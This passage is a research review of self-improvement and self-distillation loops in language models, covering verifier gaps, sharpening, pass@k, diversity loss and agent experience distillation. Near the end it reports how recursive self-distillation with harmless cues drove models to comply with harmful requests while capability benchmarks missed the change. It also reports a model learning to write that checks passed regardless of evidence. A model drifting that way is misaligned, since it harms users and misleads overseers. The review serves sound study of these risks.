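Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, propose equations for the whole course of a self-training loop. The equations use the model's uncertainty, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to an answer. Solver uncertainty, U_s, is the average for answers drawn at random. For verifier uncertainty, U_v, the model draws several answers, scores them and discards the low-scoring ones. U_v is then measured on the remaining answer with the lowest uncertainty for its length. Lower values of U_s and U_v indicate greater ability.

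The solver-verifier gap is G = U_s − U_v, and it drives both quantities down:

**rate of change of U_s = −α(kG − b)**

**rate of change of U_v = −β(kG − b)**

Here α and β describe how strongly the solver and the verifier respond to the gap, and k and b are constants. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the solver catches up. The gap then shrinks exponentially towards b/k, which can be above zero. In the simple inequality of Song and colleagues, by contrast, a gap larger than the distillation error always guarantees some progress.

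For example, suppose U_s starts at 100, U_v starts at 60, the gap settles at 4, and α is four times β. As the gap shrinks from 40 to 4, the solver's uncertainty falls by 48, from 100 to 52, and the verifier's falls by 12, from 60 to 48. The final solver is better than the original verifier. If the verifier had stayed at 60, the solver would have stopped at 64.

The closer β is to α, the longer the gap takes to close and the more the solver gains in total. If the two were equal, the gap would never close, and each round would add the same amount as the last until some other limit intervened. In these equations, then, a loop levels off because learning to answer improves the model's answers more than its ability to choose among them.

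Sun and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, for ten epochs, sampling and selecting new answers throughout. Exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty in all four combinations of dataset and verification method. In one set of runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K.

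The good fit is only modest evidence for the mechanism. An exponential curve with adjustable height, speed and limit can fit almost any series that falls smoothly and flattens out, and Sun and colleagues say they did not derive the equations from how networks learn. Uncertainty is also an imperfect proxy for ability, since a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. Predicting late epochs from early ones would be a harder test, and Sun and colleagues recommend using the equations this way to decide how long to train.

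They also compared three 1-billion-parameter models at different stages of development. The one that had already gone through reinforcement learning improved most slowly, which they interpret as a sign that it was close to its limit. But that limit can depend on how thoroughly the model checks its work. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) started with Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model that had already been through post-training, the stage after initial training on large amounts of text. They had it write eight solutions to each question and put each solution through three kinds of check, five times each. They trained only on solutions that passed all 15 checks.

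This single round raised accuracy by 10.0 points on the 2026 AIME and by 6.7 on a 2025 HMMT competition, with no answer key or outside model. In coding, training on filtered solutions raised the original model's accuracy, while training on unfiltered solutions lowered it. The improvement was smaller and less consistent at 0.6 billion parameters. Lee and Liang's result shows that heavier checking can open a gap in a well-trained model, but they did not repeat the loop, so it doesn't show how soon the gap would close again.

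### Sharpening towards the most probable answer

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for how a model can improve without outside information. A standard result in information theory implies that processing a model's own outputs cannot create information the model didn't already have, but the paper argues that some of this information is hard to extract. A language model can easily compute the probability of a complete answer it is shown, but finding the most probable complete answer can be extremely hard because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length.

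"Sharpening" means training a model towards the answers in which it has the most confidence. In the version analysed mathematically, confidence is the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of questions, it gives the original model's most probable answer with probability at least 1 − δ.

One way to sharpen is to reward high-probability answers while a penalty holds the model near its starting point. With a penalty strength of 1, the ideal result squares each answer's probability and rescales the total to 100%. If three answers begin at 50%, 30% and 20%, repeating this step gives:

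| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 66% | 87% | 98% |
| B | 30% | 24% | 11% | 2% |
| C | 20% | 11% | 2% | below 0.1% |

Squaring never changes which answer is most probable, so repeating it raises accuracy on this question to 100% if A is correct and lowers it to zero if B is correct. Averaged over many questions, accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which the original model's most probable answer was right. Extending the theory to several rounds is an inference, because the theorems concern one phase of training with the original model's probabilities as the reward. Real training can also change which answer is most probable, because learning from one question affects the answers to others.

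How much sampling this takes depends on coverage. Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as the average, over questions, of 1 divided by the probability of the most probable answer. If that probability is 10% on half the questions and 0.1% on the rest, the coefficient is the average of 10 and 1,000, or 505. They prove that if a method can only draw samples from the original model and evaluate their probabilities, the number of samples it needs in the worst case grows in proportion to this coefficient. A loop with a limited budget may therefore level off before it is fully sharpened, with the hardest questions accounting for most of the samples needed.

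The theory helps only if confidence goes along with correctness, because training a model on its most probable solutions also entrenches the mistakes it is confident about. On MATH, correct solutions from Phi-3.5-Mini tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. Choosing the most probable of 50 sampled solutions also beat the model's ordinary word-by-word choice in many combinations of model and task, and training could transfer some of that improvement to the model.

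The table also shows that early acceleration is weak evidence of new ability. Answer A gains 16 points in the first round, 21 in the second and 11 in the third, even though the loop receives no outside input.

### What true labels add

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the shortfall comes from the model's own judgement. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which every person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model must work out who is which. Each puzzle has one solution, which a program can check, and adding people to the puzzle makes it harder.

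A Gemma 3 model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one repeatedly. If a large enough majority of the verdicts agreed, the solution counted as correct or incorrect, and otherwise the researchers dropped it. Training then raised the probability of accepted solutions relative to rejected ones. In a second version, the model revised its solutions after its own feedback, and trained on pairs in which it had rejected a solution and accepted the revision. For comparison, Qi and colleagues ran the same training with labels from the true solutions. All three sizes trained on puzzles with two or three people and faced up to eight in the test (accuracy in %):

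| Gemma 3 model | Start | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The small model's gain is even weaker than it looks, because the 8.4% accuracy comes from the best of four majority thresholds, and the other three lowered accuracy to between 5.6% and 6.5%. True labels raised the same model to 12.5%, so it was generating some useful solutions but couldn't identify them. With revision, the 12-billion-parameter model nearly matched the result from true labels.

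Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its verdicts help more than they harm. Three sizes of one model family are too few to establish such a threshold. Qwen2.5-7B started at 17.3% and still gained 2 points from its own verdicts, compared with 13 from true labels.

Repeating the loop did little to close the gap. With the best threshold in each round, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. Three of the four thresholds in the third round produced lower scores than the best second-round model. Presenting easier puzzles before harder ones raised the best result only to 44.8%.

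After one round of training on its own verdicts, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.7%. A second round with true labels raised the score to 53.2%, while a second round on its own verdicts, using the same starting model and puzzles, raised it only to 43.3%. The model was therefore still producing better solutions than it could reliably identify, which supports Song and colleagues' explanation that verification limits the loop. It also means that a plateau under self-verification is not a fixed limit on what the network can learn.

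The same method achieved less when the training questions weren't puzzles. After training on questions from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and open-ended science questions, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points on a set of 500 competition problems and nothing on GSM8K. The model's verdicts may be less reliable on such questions, but Qi and colleagues couldn't tell whether this or the change in training material explained the smaller gains.

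### A loop with an exact checker

Strozzi's experiment with text-transforming programs eliminates wrong verdicts by using an exact interpreter to check answers. He generated random programs in a small special-purpose language and ran them on names, dates, emails and codes to obtain examples. For instance, the model is shown that "Zoe Lee" becomes "L" and "Al Roy" becomes "R", and has to write a program that also works on hidden examples. Building a task from a known program takes little compute, but it is hard for the model to recover a program from two examples.

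Strozzi used Qwen3-4B on a single graphics card, without any larger model. He first fine-tuned it to write programs in this language. In each round, the current model attempted new tasks, and he trained the next model on the programs the current model wrote that worked on the hidden examples. The original programs behind the tasks never entered the training data. He tested the models on 200 easy tasks and 200 hard ones, whose programs could have one more component than any in training.

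| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in pass@8 over four runs, round 1 | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Average gain in pass@8 over four runs, round 2 | 1.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Pass@8 in one run, start and after two rounds | 46% → 53% | 38% → 46% |
| Pass@64 in the same run | 68% → 61.5% | 57.5% → 52.5% |

With 64 samples, the starting model solved more tasks in all four runs, by a margin of 6 to 13 on the easy set and 7 to 15 on the hard set.

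By his strict definition, the loop would compound if gains accelerated or if the trained model with 8 samples overtook the starting model with 64. The trained model stayed well below the starting model, at 53% against 68% in one comparison and 46% against 57.5% in the other.

The evidence on whether improvement speeds up or slows down is weaker. Strozzi writes that improvement slowed in every run, but the detailed counts for one run show 8 additional hard tasks solved in the first round and 8 more in the second. When he split the examples into visible and hidden sets in six different ways, the gain in that run rose from 3.2 points to 3.9. Average improvement over four runs does slow down, but a difference of a few tasks can change the pattern in any single run.

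The fall in pass@64 shows that the trained model solved fewer tasks in total, but it might have gained some tasks that the starting model couldn't solve while losing a larger number that it could. Comparing the two models task by task, with many more samples, would settle this.

Part of the limit is visible in the starting model. With 64 samples, it found a program that fit the two visible examples on 79% of the easy tasks, but it found one that also worked on the hidden examples on only 68%. On the 11% that make up the difference, every program that fit the visible examples failed on the hidden ones. The interpreter rejected these programs, so the tasks supplied no training data. Better selection can't help on these tasks, because none of the samples was correct.

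The trained model lost coverage at 64 samples, evidently because distillation concentrated it on fewer solutions. This can happen even when every training answer is correct. Wrong training data can't explain the loss here, and neither can shrinking variety in the data, since the average number of different correct programs collected per solved task rose from 2.8 to 4.1 between rounds.

Strozzi cautions that he tested only one small model on one type of task for two rounds, using only supervised fine-tuning on successful programs. His loop doesn't reward the model for trying unusual approaches, and he suggests that an exact checker like his may prevent compounding because it reinforces only what the model already finds. Longer training with reinforcement learning might produce different results.

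### New ability or cheaper access?

Researchers disagree about what that longer training does. In Strozzi's account of the dispute, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one sample per problem, but the original models solved more with many samples, and the set of problems the trained models could solve shrank as training went on. The original models could also produce the trained models' successful solutions. On this view, training lets a model use its existing ability with fewer samples, and only distillation from a stronger teacher adds new ways of reasoning.

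Nvidia's ProRL (2025) is the main counterexample. It trained a model for thousands of steps on varied tasks, limited how far the model could move from a reference model, and periodically replaced that reference with a newer one. Pass@k rose at all values of k, and the trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt, including graph-colouring problems larger than any in training.

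Whether training seems to add a new ability depends on how many attempts the original model gets. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem on each attempt from one in a million to one in ten. With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 0.006% to 99.9%, which looks like a new ability. With ten million attempts, the original model would almost certainly have solved the problem too, so training seems only to have reduced the number of attempts needed. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts very little would count as new.

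A very large k also causes a problem, because lucky guesses start to count. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses include the right one about 63% of the time. A high pass@1,000 on such a test doesn't establish that the original model could reason its way to the answer.

Strozzi raises a different doubt about measured success rates of zero, which is that the samples may be too small. In his experiment, the starting model seemed unable to solve some kinds of task, but each of those kinds had at most five test tasks. On larger samples of the same kinds, the model solved between 5% and 38%. Studies that claim a new ability should therefore test enough problems and attempts to show that the starting model's success rate really is zero. But Strozzi's result doesn't show that the zeros in ProRL were false, and it doesn't explain the reported rise in pass@k at other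 values of k.

Results from self-training loops do not settle on one side either:

| Experiment | What selected the training answers | Effect on success with many samples |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | The model's own verdicts | Lower |
| The same model | Verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter model | Lower |
| The same model | True answers | No decline |
| Singh and colleagues, largest model | Tests or known answers | Higher |
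| Qi and colleagues | The model's own verdicts | About the same at 32 samples |
| Strozzi | An exact interpreter | Lower at 64 samples |

Narrowing is common but not inevitable. Reliable labels seem to help, although Strozzi's result shows that they are not always enough. The experiments differ in their tasks, models and numbers of samples, so we can't tell from the table which difference matters. None of the table's 2026 results repeats ProRL's long training with exploration and a changing reference model, so they can't refute ProRL's result.

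The changing reference model could plausibly explain the disagreement. In Mroueh's formula for GRPO, the success rate on a question that started at 20% settled near 41%, because the penalty kept pulling the model back towards its starting point. If the 41% model becomes the new reference, the formula predicts that the rate will settle at about 67%. In that case, the training setup causes the plateau, and updating the reference raises it.

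This works only for problems that the model sometimes solves, since a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero however often the reference changes. To improve on a problem it never solves, the model has to find a first solution through exploration or learn from training on related problems. ProRL's varied tasks may have included such related problems, but testing this would require training on narrower sets of tasks for just as long and checking whether the previously unsolved problems remain unsolved.

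## How can distillation weaken the next round of amplification?

Distillation can weaken the amplifier it depends on, as when Strozzi's training lowered pass@64. The recurrence from the first section can't represent this because its gain depends only on the model's present ability.

To fix this, let u be the model's unaided score and a its amplified score, so that the gain is a − u. If distillation transfers 60% of the gain, a round becomes

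**next u = u + 0.6 × (a − u)**

**next a = a + e**

where e is the effect of training on the amplified score. With u starting at 40 and a at 60, the unaided score develops as follows:

| Effect on the amplified score, e | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 a round | 40 | 52 | 59.8 | 65.9 |
| None | 40 | 52 | 56.8 | 58.7 |
| −10 a round | 40 | 52 | 50.8 | 44.3 |

The unaided score u is 52 after the first round in all three runs, because a change in the amplified score a affects u only one round later. In the bottom row, a is already 50 by then, which is below u, so the next distillation makes the model worse. A developer can't tell the runs apart after one round by measuring u alone, but can by also measuring a.

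### Losing variety

*SPECTRUM* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked both correctness and variety in a loop with no verifier. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, wrote 16 programs for each of 291 exercises from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. The researchers trained the model on all 4,656 programs, right or wrong, and repeated this for five rounds. They then drew 64 programs for each of 500 test problems and counted the different structures among the correct ones. Two programs counted as the same if they differed only in formatting, documentation or, in clear cases, the names of local variables.

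| | Start | After five plain rounds | After five rounds with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 37.9% | 41.5% | 40.3% |
| Pass@16 | 65.7% | 65.6% | 66.2% |
| Pass@64 | 72.0% | 70.4% | 72.6% |
| Different correct structures per problem | 12.8 | 8.5 | 11.5 |

In a separate set of 16 samples per problem, pass@1 (the success rate of a single attempt) rose in every plain round, while the number of correct structures fell in every round. The model also solved 8 fewer problems when given 64 attempts at each.

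The sampling settings probably explain why pass@1 rose even though nobody removed the wrong programs. The model generated its training data at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely words more likely than in the model's own distribution. Two continuations with probabilities of 60% and 40% appear in the data at 62% and 38%. If the model copied the data perfectly each time, five rounds of sampling and training would take them to 78% and 22%. This is a weak form of the sharpening that Huang and colleagues analysed, and it helps when the more likely continuation is the right one.

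Repeated sampling amplifies a model only if the attempts differ. Suppose a model solves half of its problems on 90% of tries and the other half on 10%. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@16 is about 91%. If training moves those rates to 100% and 2%, pass@1 rises to 51% but pass@16 falls to 64%, so a checker that picks from 16 samples now adds 13 points instead of 41. Tree search has the same weakness because it spends its simulations mainly on moves that the network gives a reasonable probability.

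Pass@k doesn't measure all of the loss. Long and colleagues prove that two models can have the same pass@k for every k even when one always writes the same correct program and the other writes many different ones. The difference matters if a later round has to find the fastest program, or includes harder problems that only one of the approaches solves.

The damage was larger on a benchmark outside the training set. On 200 introductory problems from APPS, another coding benchmark, plain self-distillation lowered pass@1 only from 15.5% to 15.2%, but it lowered pass@16 from 41.5% to 35.5%. But on HumanEval+, a third coding benchmark, pass@16 rose by about a point.

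The remedy, SPECTRUM, changes only how the model generates its training data. It uses 50 problems with reference solutions to measure which directions in the model's attention signals most affect the probability of those solutions. (Attention is the part of a language model that carries information from one position in the text to another.) While the model generates the next training set, SPECTRUM weakens the less important directions by up to half. It then restores the original weights and trains the model on all the generated text.

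With this remedy, the model kept 90% of its initial number of correct structures, compared with 66% under plain self-distillation. Access to the reference solutions alone can't explain the difference, because a control that used the same 50 solutions but deleted half of the directions also kept only 66%. More random sampling also preserved variety, but pass@1 fell from 37.8% to 36.0%.

SPECTRUM did not prevent the loss on APPS, where its pass@16 ended at 34.0%, slightly below the plain loop's. The theory bounds how much the damping can disturb the attention signals, but the evidence that the programs stay varied comes only from an experiment with one training run per method on one small model.

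### Losing the use of extra context

Agents are models that act step by step and receive the result of each action. Their amplifier is often a record of past attempts. *ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which an agent attempts a task and then summarises the attempt. The summary contains a minimal plan and the critical actions if the attempt succeeded, or a diagnosis if it failed. A frozen copy of the model acts as teacher and receives this summary. The student learns to match the teacher's word probabilities without seeing the summary, then becomes the teacher for the next cycle.

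Jin and colleagues tested two existing methods of this kind. In OEL (online experiential learning), the student writes fresh responses throughout training and the teacher corrects them. In their offline version of SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), the student writes its responses once, at the start of each cycle. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B on unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The untrained model succeeded on 57.0% of these tasks.

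| Method | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEL | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| SDPO | 66.1% | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 72.1% | 73.2% | 75.3% |
| Imitating successful attempts only | 60.4% | 61.2% | 63.8% |

OEL gained almost 10 points in the first cycle and was 15.6 points below the untrained model after the third. Across two model sizes and three sets of tasks, it finished below its own first-cycle score in all six combinations, and SDPO did so in five. Simple imitation of the agent's successful attempts, with no summaries involved, gained less at first but had overtaken both by the third cycle. (It was no safe alternative, because on crafting tasks it ended below the untrained 8-billion-parameter model.)

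To see what happened to the amplifier, Jin and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen3-4B the same 128 tasks after every cycle, with and without a fixed set of summaries. All three versions below use OEL with ReSAIL's changes to the distillation step. They differ in whether a further term, called retention, holds the model near the teacher from the start of the cycle. Each cell gives success without the summary, then with it:

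| Retention | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6%, 49.2% | 60.4%, 61.5% | 58.9%, 52.6% | 45.6%, 44.8% |
| On answers without the summary | 39.6%, 49.2% | 52.1%, 54.7% | 66.7%, 61.5% | 65.9%, 62.2% |
| On answers with the summary | 39.6%, 49.2% | 57.3%, 58.9% | 63.5%, 69.8% | 67.2%, 70.3% |

The top row resembles the bottom row of the worked example. In the second cycle, the score with the summary dropped by 9 points, while the score without it barely moved. In the next cycle, the score without the summary fell by 13 points. We would expect this order if the teacher deteriorates first and the student then learns from it, but the evidence comes from one training run.

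### What the ReSAIL ablations show

ReSAIL has three parts. Selection compares the teacher's word probabilities with and without the summary at every step, and trains only on the 5% of steps where they differ most. Balancing gives equal weight to each attempt that contains selected steps. Retention protects the behaviour that the next cycle depends on by showing the student the summary as well, and penalising it for departing from the frozen teacher's answers given the same summary.

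Jin and colleagues added the parts to OEL separately and together, again with Qwen3-4B on unfamiliar household tasks:

| Added to OEL | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.1% | 46.1% | 38.5% |
| Selection | 61.5% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Balancing | 51.3% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Retention | 49.0% | 49.7% | 53.9% |
| All three | 57.3% | 63.5% | 67.2% |

Selection alone gave the best result in the first cycle but the worst in the third, so a comparison after one round would have favored it. Selection makes each round transfer more of the gain, but it does nothing to keep the teacher useful. The choice of steps still matters. In the full method, training on a random 5% of steps gave 45.8% after one cycle, while training on the least affected 5% gave 40.4%.

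The evidence for retention in general is stronger than the evidence for retaining the use of summaries in particular. In the previous table, ordinary retention, a penalty that never showed the student a summary, gave an unaided score of 65.9% in the third cycle. ReSAIL's version gave 67.2%, and the difference is within the variation between sampling runs. Most of the benefit over three cycles may therefore come from keeping the model close to its earlier self. The two versions do differ in what they leave for a fourth cycle to build on. Summaries lowered success by 3.7 points with ordinary retention but raised it by 3.1 points with ReSAIL's version. Jin and colleagues did not run a fourth cycle, so they did not test whether this difference matters.

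Retention also has drawbacks. In the first cycle, the full method used 23% more training computation than OEL. Doubling the penalty's strength lowered the third-cycle score from 67.2% to 63.3%, presumably because it also held back useful change.

### Copying confidence without the information

A teacher with privileged information can teach behaviour that makes sense only with that information. If the teacher has read in a summary that the key is in the third drawer, it goes straight to that drawer. A student that copies this without the summary learns to open a drawer without looking for the key first.

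*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in agents that use apps and repair software. The trained agents behaved as if they had information they had never seen, and at worst they performed below the untrained model. The paper's alternative keeps the privileged information in the prompt during practice but never uses it to define the training target. This method had the best average score in every setting, with relative gains of 7% to 58% over ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO.

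*Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a related failure in agents that answer questions by searching the web. When the teacher received all the notes from past attempts at once, 64% of the third-round model's answers were premature, and in one example it answered without searching. When a selector gave the teacher only the notes relevant to the current step, none were. This is probably because a teacher that sees every note has less need to search, so its student learns to skip the search.

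The content of the notes mattered too. Notes about individual attempts raised scores in the first round, but in later rounds scores fell below the original model's. In a sample of these notes, 74% contained a specific web address or domain and only 4% contained a reusable strategy. The gains lasted longer with notes that stated general principles, 84% of which contained a reusable strategy.

Chen and colleagues also measured "experience-use ability", or how much a trained model still gains from having its notes in context. This corresponds to a − u in the recurrence. Models trained with step-by-step notes could still benefit from new notes in later rounds, while models trained with all the notes at once got worse both with and without notes.

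Even with general notes given step by step, performance could still decline if the teacher only corrected text that the student had written. The student may already have made a mistake by then, and the teacher can only improve the next few words. Chen and colleagues got more stable results by having the teacher carry out whole tasks and training the student on the good attempts. Jin and colleagues point out that this requires running the environment again, which isn't always possible.

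### Why did another agent loop keep improving?

In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop for five cycles and saw no collapse. In each cycle, an agent played six text-adventure games four times each, with its earlier attempts in context. The researchers then trained it to reproduce its improved decisions without that context, cleared the context and started again. With only 20 attempts per game in total, the average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 out of 100.

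| | Jin and colleagues | Gou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the test | Household and crafting tasks, some of an unfamiliar kind | The six games used in training |
| What the teacher receives | A summary of one attempt | A condensed history of several attempts |
| What the student copies | Word probabilities along its own text | Complete decisions written by the teacher |
| Model | Qwen3 with extended reasoning turned off | An in-house model, prompted to reason at length when teaching |
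| Cycles | 3 | 5 |

Training the student on complete decisions written by the teacher clearly helped in the games. In a single-cycle comparison on two of them, it kept 97% and 98% of the improvement that the context had provided, while training on the student's own text kept 9% and 0.4%. Gou and colleagues suggest that a student without the context almost never reaches the good decisions by itself, so a teacher that only comments on the student's text has no chance to teach them.

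But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same basic method produced steady improvement in Gou and colleagues' tests but not in Jin and colleagues' tests, which adapted it to single-attempt summaries. There, Qwen3-8B's score on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 57.0% to 62.0%, then fell to 56.0% and 46.6%.

The most important difference is probably that the games stayed the same. A fact from an earlier attempt, such as which room contains the pistol, is still true in the test, so the agent is right to act on it without looking. In a new household task, the object may be somewhere else. Five cycles on fixed games show that an agent can accumulate task-specific knowledge in its weights, but not that its general skill compounds.

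Gou and colleagues' software experiments, which used one cycle, support this reading. Training raised the success rate from 5.3% to 51.4% on 749 tasks for which the agent had collected experience, but only from 4.6% to 8.8% on 494 other tasks. Some of the skill carried over to the other tasks, but most of the gain depended on having seen the task before.

### Gains that a single pass can't hold

Distillation can also fail because the network cannot compute the amplified answer directly. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes text through a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more to work on in parallel, but does not add layers. Each word the model writes and reads back gives it another pass through all the layers, so a written chain of reasoning provides sequential steps that a direct answer lacks.

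He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any procedure with a constant number of such passes can reach. One of their test problems is equivalent to following a twelve-sided die through a series of turns and naming its final orientation, one of 60. The order of the turns matters, so the model can't just count how often each turn occurs. For long enough series, the ceiling is the rate for blind guessing, 1 in 60, or 1.7%. (For models whose numerical precision grows with the input, the proof needs the standard assumption that two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different.)

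Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every turn were right every time, for up to 128 turns. Replacing the written steps with filler reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Other networks were trained to answer without writing anything, using the correct orientation after every turn as a training signal. With two layers, a network could follow about 8 turns, with four layers about 30, and with eight layers about 110. Training can therefore move some sequential work into the network, up to a length that depends on its depth.

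This limit applies to any model that answers directly, whatever its training data or method. If a loop amplifies a model through longer reasoning and then distils the result into direct answers, the distilled model will keep nearly all of the gain on short problems but almost none on long ones. A larger network only raises the limit, but a distilled model can avoid it if it still writes out the necessary steps.

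Trained networks can also perform well below their theoretical limit. On a related problem that a shallow network can solve in principle, the networks without written steps reached only 25% accuracy at 128 turns. When He and colleagues trained models to write down only some of the intermediate orientations, accuracy stayed at the guessing rate. A four-layer network can follow about 30 turns in one pass, so this second failure must be at least partly a failure to learn.

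For real mathematics problems, nobody knows how accurate a model can become without written reasoning. He et al. took four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, replaced their reasoning with filler and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. These models had not been trained to answer directly, so the losses show how much they currently rely on written reasoning. Distillation could probably recover part of the lost accuracy.

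### What shortening the reasoning removes

Shortening the reasoning is less extreme than removing it. The theory by He and colleagues implies that a developer can cut repetition and unnecessary checks, but not steps that depend on one another. In practice, it can be hard to tell what is safe to cut. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained on reasoning that had been filtered to remove low-probability words, including the "Wait" that often precedes a correction. In one case study, the trained model made an arithmetic error and then repeated itself until it reached its length limit, with high confidence throughout. A few case studies can't establish how common this is, but a model that can't correct itself gains less from longer reasoning, which is the amplifier for the next round.

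Backtracking search is also hard to distil, because the useful path becomes clear only after several others have failed. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that attempts to distil such a search into step-by-step reasoning failed on every network tried. The networks learned to write that a step had passed its check, regardless of the evidence. The puzzles studied had no direct line of reasoning to the solution that a model could have imitated. According to the paper, a model can avoid this problem by memorising the finite structure of the search space instead of learning to search it.

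Some of the benefit of reasoning comes from knowledge that the model works out again each time, rather than from sequential computation itself. A developer can write this knowledge down once. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) turned such knowledge into short written skills and placed them in the prompt of GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning mode turned off. On four benchmarks, reasoning had added between 2.5 and 25.8 points, and the skills recovered from 55% to more than 100% of that gain. In ALFWorld, the model without reasoning often forgot to heat, cool or clean an object before putting it away. The skill reduced this error from 35.9% of the relevant tasks to 11.5%.

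This approach keeps the skills in the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't damage the next round in the ways described above. But the unaided model remains only as capable as before, so gains can build up only in the collection of skills.

### Damage that capability scores miss

A loop can preserve u and a on every capability test and still change the model for the worse. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, and 20 harmful requests that both models refused or answered safely. The teacher received each request with a harmless cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The student learned to match the teacher's answer without seeing the cue. After each update, the student also became the new teacher.

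The models gradually began to comply with harmful requests, including ones that were not in the training set. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 unsafe questions, training on answers written by the teacher with the cue "Excellent" had this effect:

| Model | Compliance at the start | After repeated self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 26% | 94% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31% | 97% |

Training along the student's own answers had a smaller but still large effect, with up to 73% compliance for Qwen3. Scores on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of instruction following, did not fall, so these benchmarks alone would not have revealed the harm.

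The result depends on the repetition. Compliance did not rise when Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the original model as the teacher throughout, and ordinary fine-tuning on the 20 safe answers slightly lowered it. The control cue "Do not help with my request" did not produce the large increases seen with the other cues.

They suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that each round adds to the change. Suppose a cue multiplies the odds of a compliant opening by 1.1, and the model starts with a 1% chance of one. Training towards a frozen teacher raises this chance to 1.1% and no further. If the student instead matches the teacher perfectly in each round and then replaces it, and the cue keeps its effect, the chance passes 50% after 49 rounds. These steps all go in the same direction, unlike those of the random walk in lucarade's objection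 to iterated amplification.

The measurements support only part of this account. As training went on, the models' first words did move furthest from the original. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the cues to the original models' prompts, compliance stayed about the same or fell. Testing a cue once before starting the loop would therefore not have shown how the loop would turn out.

Compliance rose more in larger models. It rose by 64 points in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, while the smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly safer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to larger models responding more strongly to context, which also makes self-distillation more effective for useful purposes.

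More realistic feedback led to the same problem. A second language model played a friendly user who was told to accept refusals. In one setup, this user stated a preference for clear or useful explanations before each answer. Training Qwen3 on the answers that the teacher then wrote raised compliance from 31% to as much as 64%. When the user instead reacted to the student's own answers, compliance rose to as much as 55%. These reactions were always positive, so once the model began to comply, the user praised its harmful answers too.

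The main results are closer to a worst case than to a typical outcome. For each setting, Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded models whose output had broken down, then chose the point in training with the most misalignment on a separate set of questions. In their early trials, training on randomly chosen harmless requests caused no misalignment. Compliance reached 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4 when they trained only on harmless requests selected by a method designed to find the most damaging ones. They leave open whether safety would also erode in a loop that selects tasks to improve a useful skill such as coding.

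## When do errors in selection turn improvement into decline?

Most of the loops described so far have a verifier or a better-informed teacher that decides what the model should learn. Without one, each round samples from a model and trains the next model on every sample, good or bad. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied repeated rounds of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) and called the resulting decline "model collapse". In the early stage, the model loses rare kinds of output. By the late stage, its output has little in common with the original data and often little variety.

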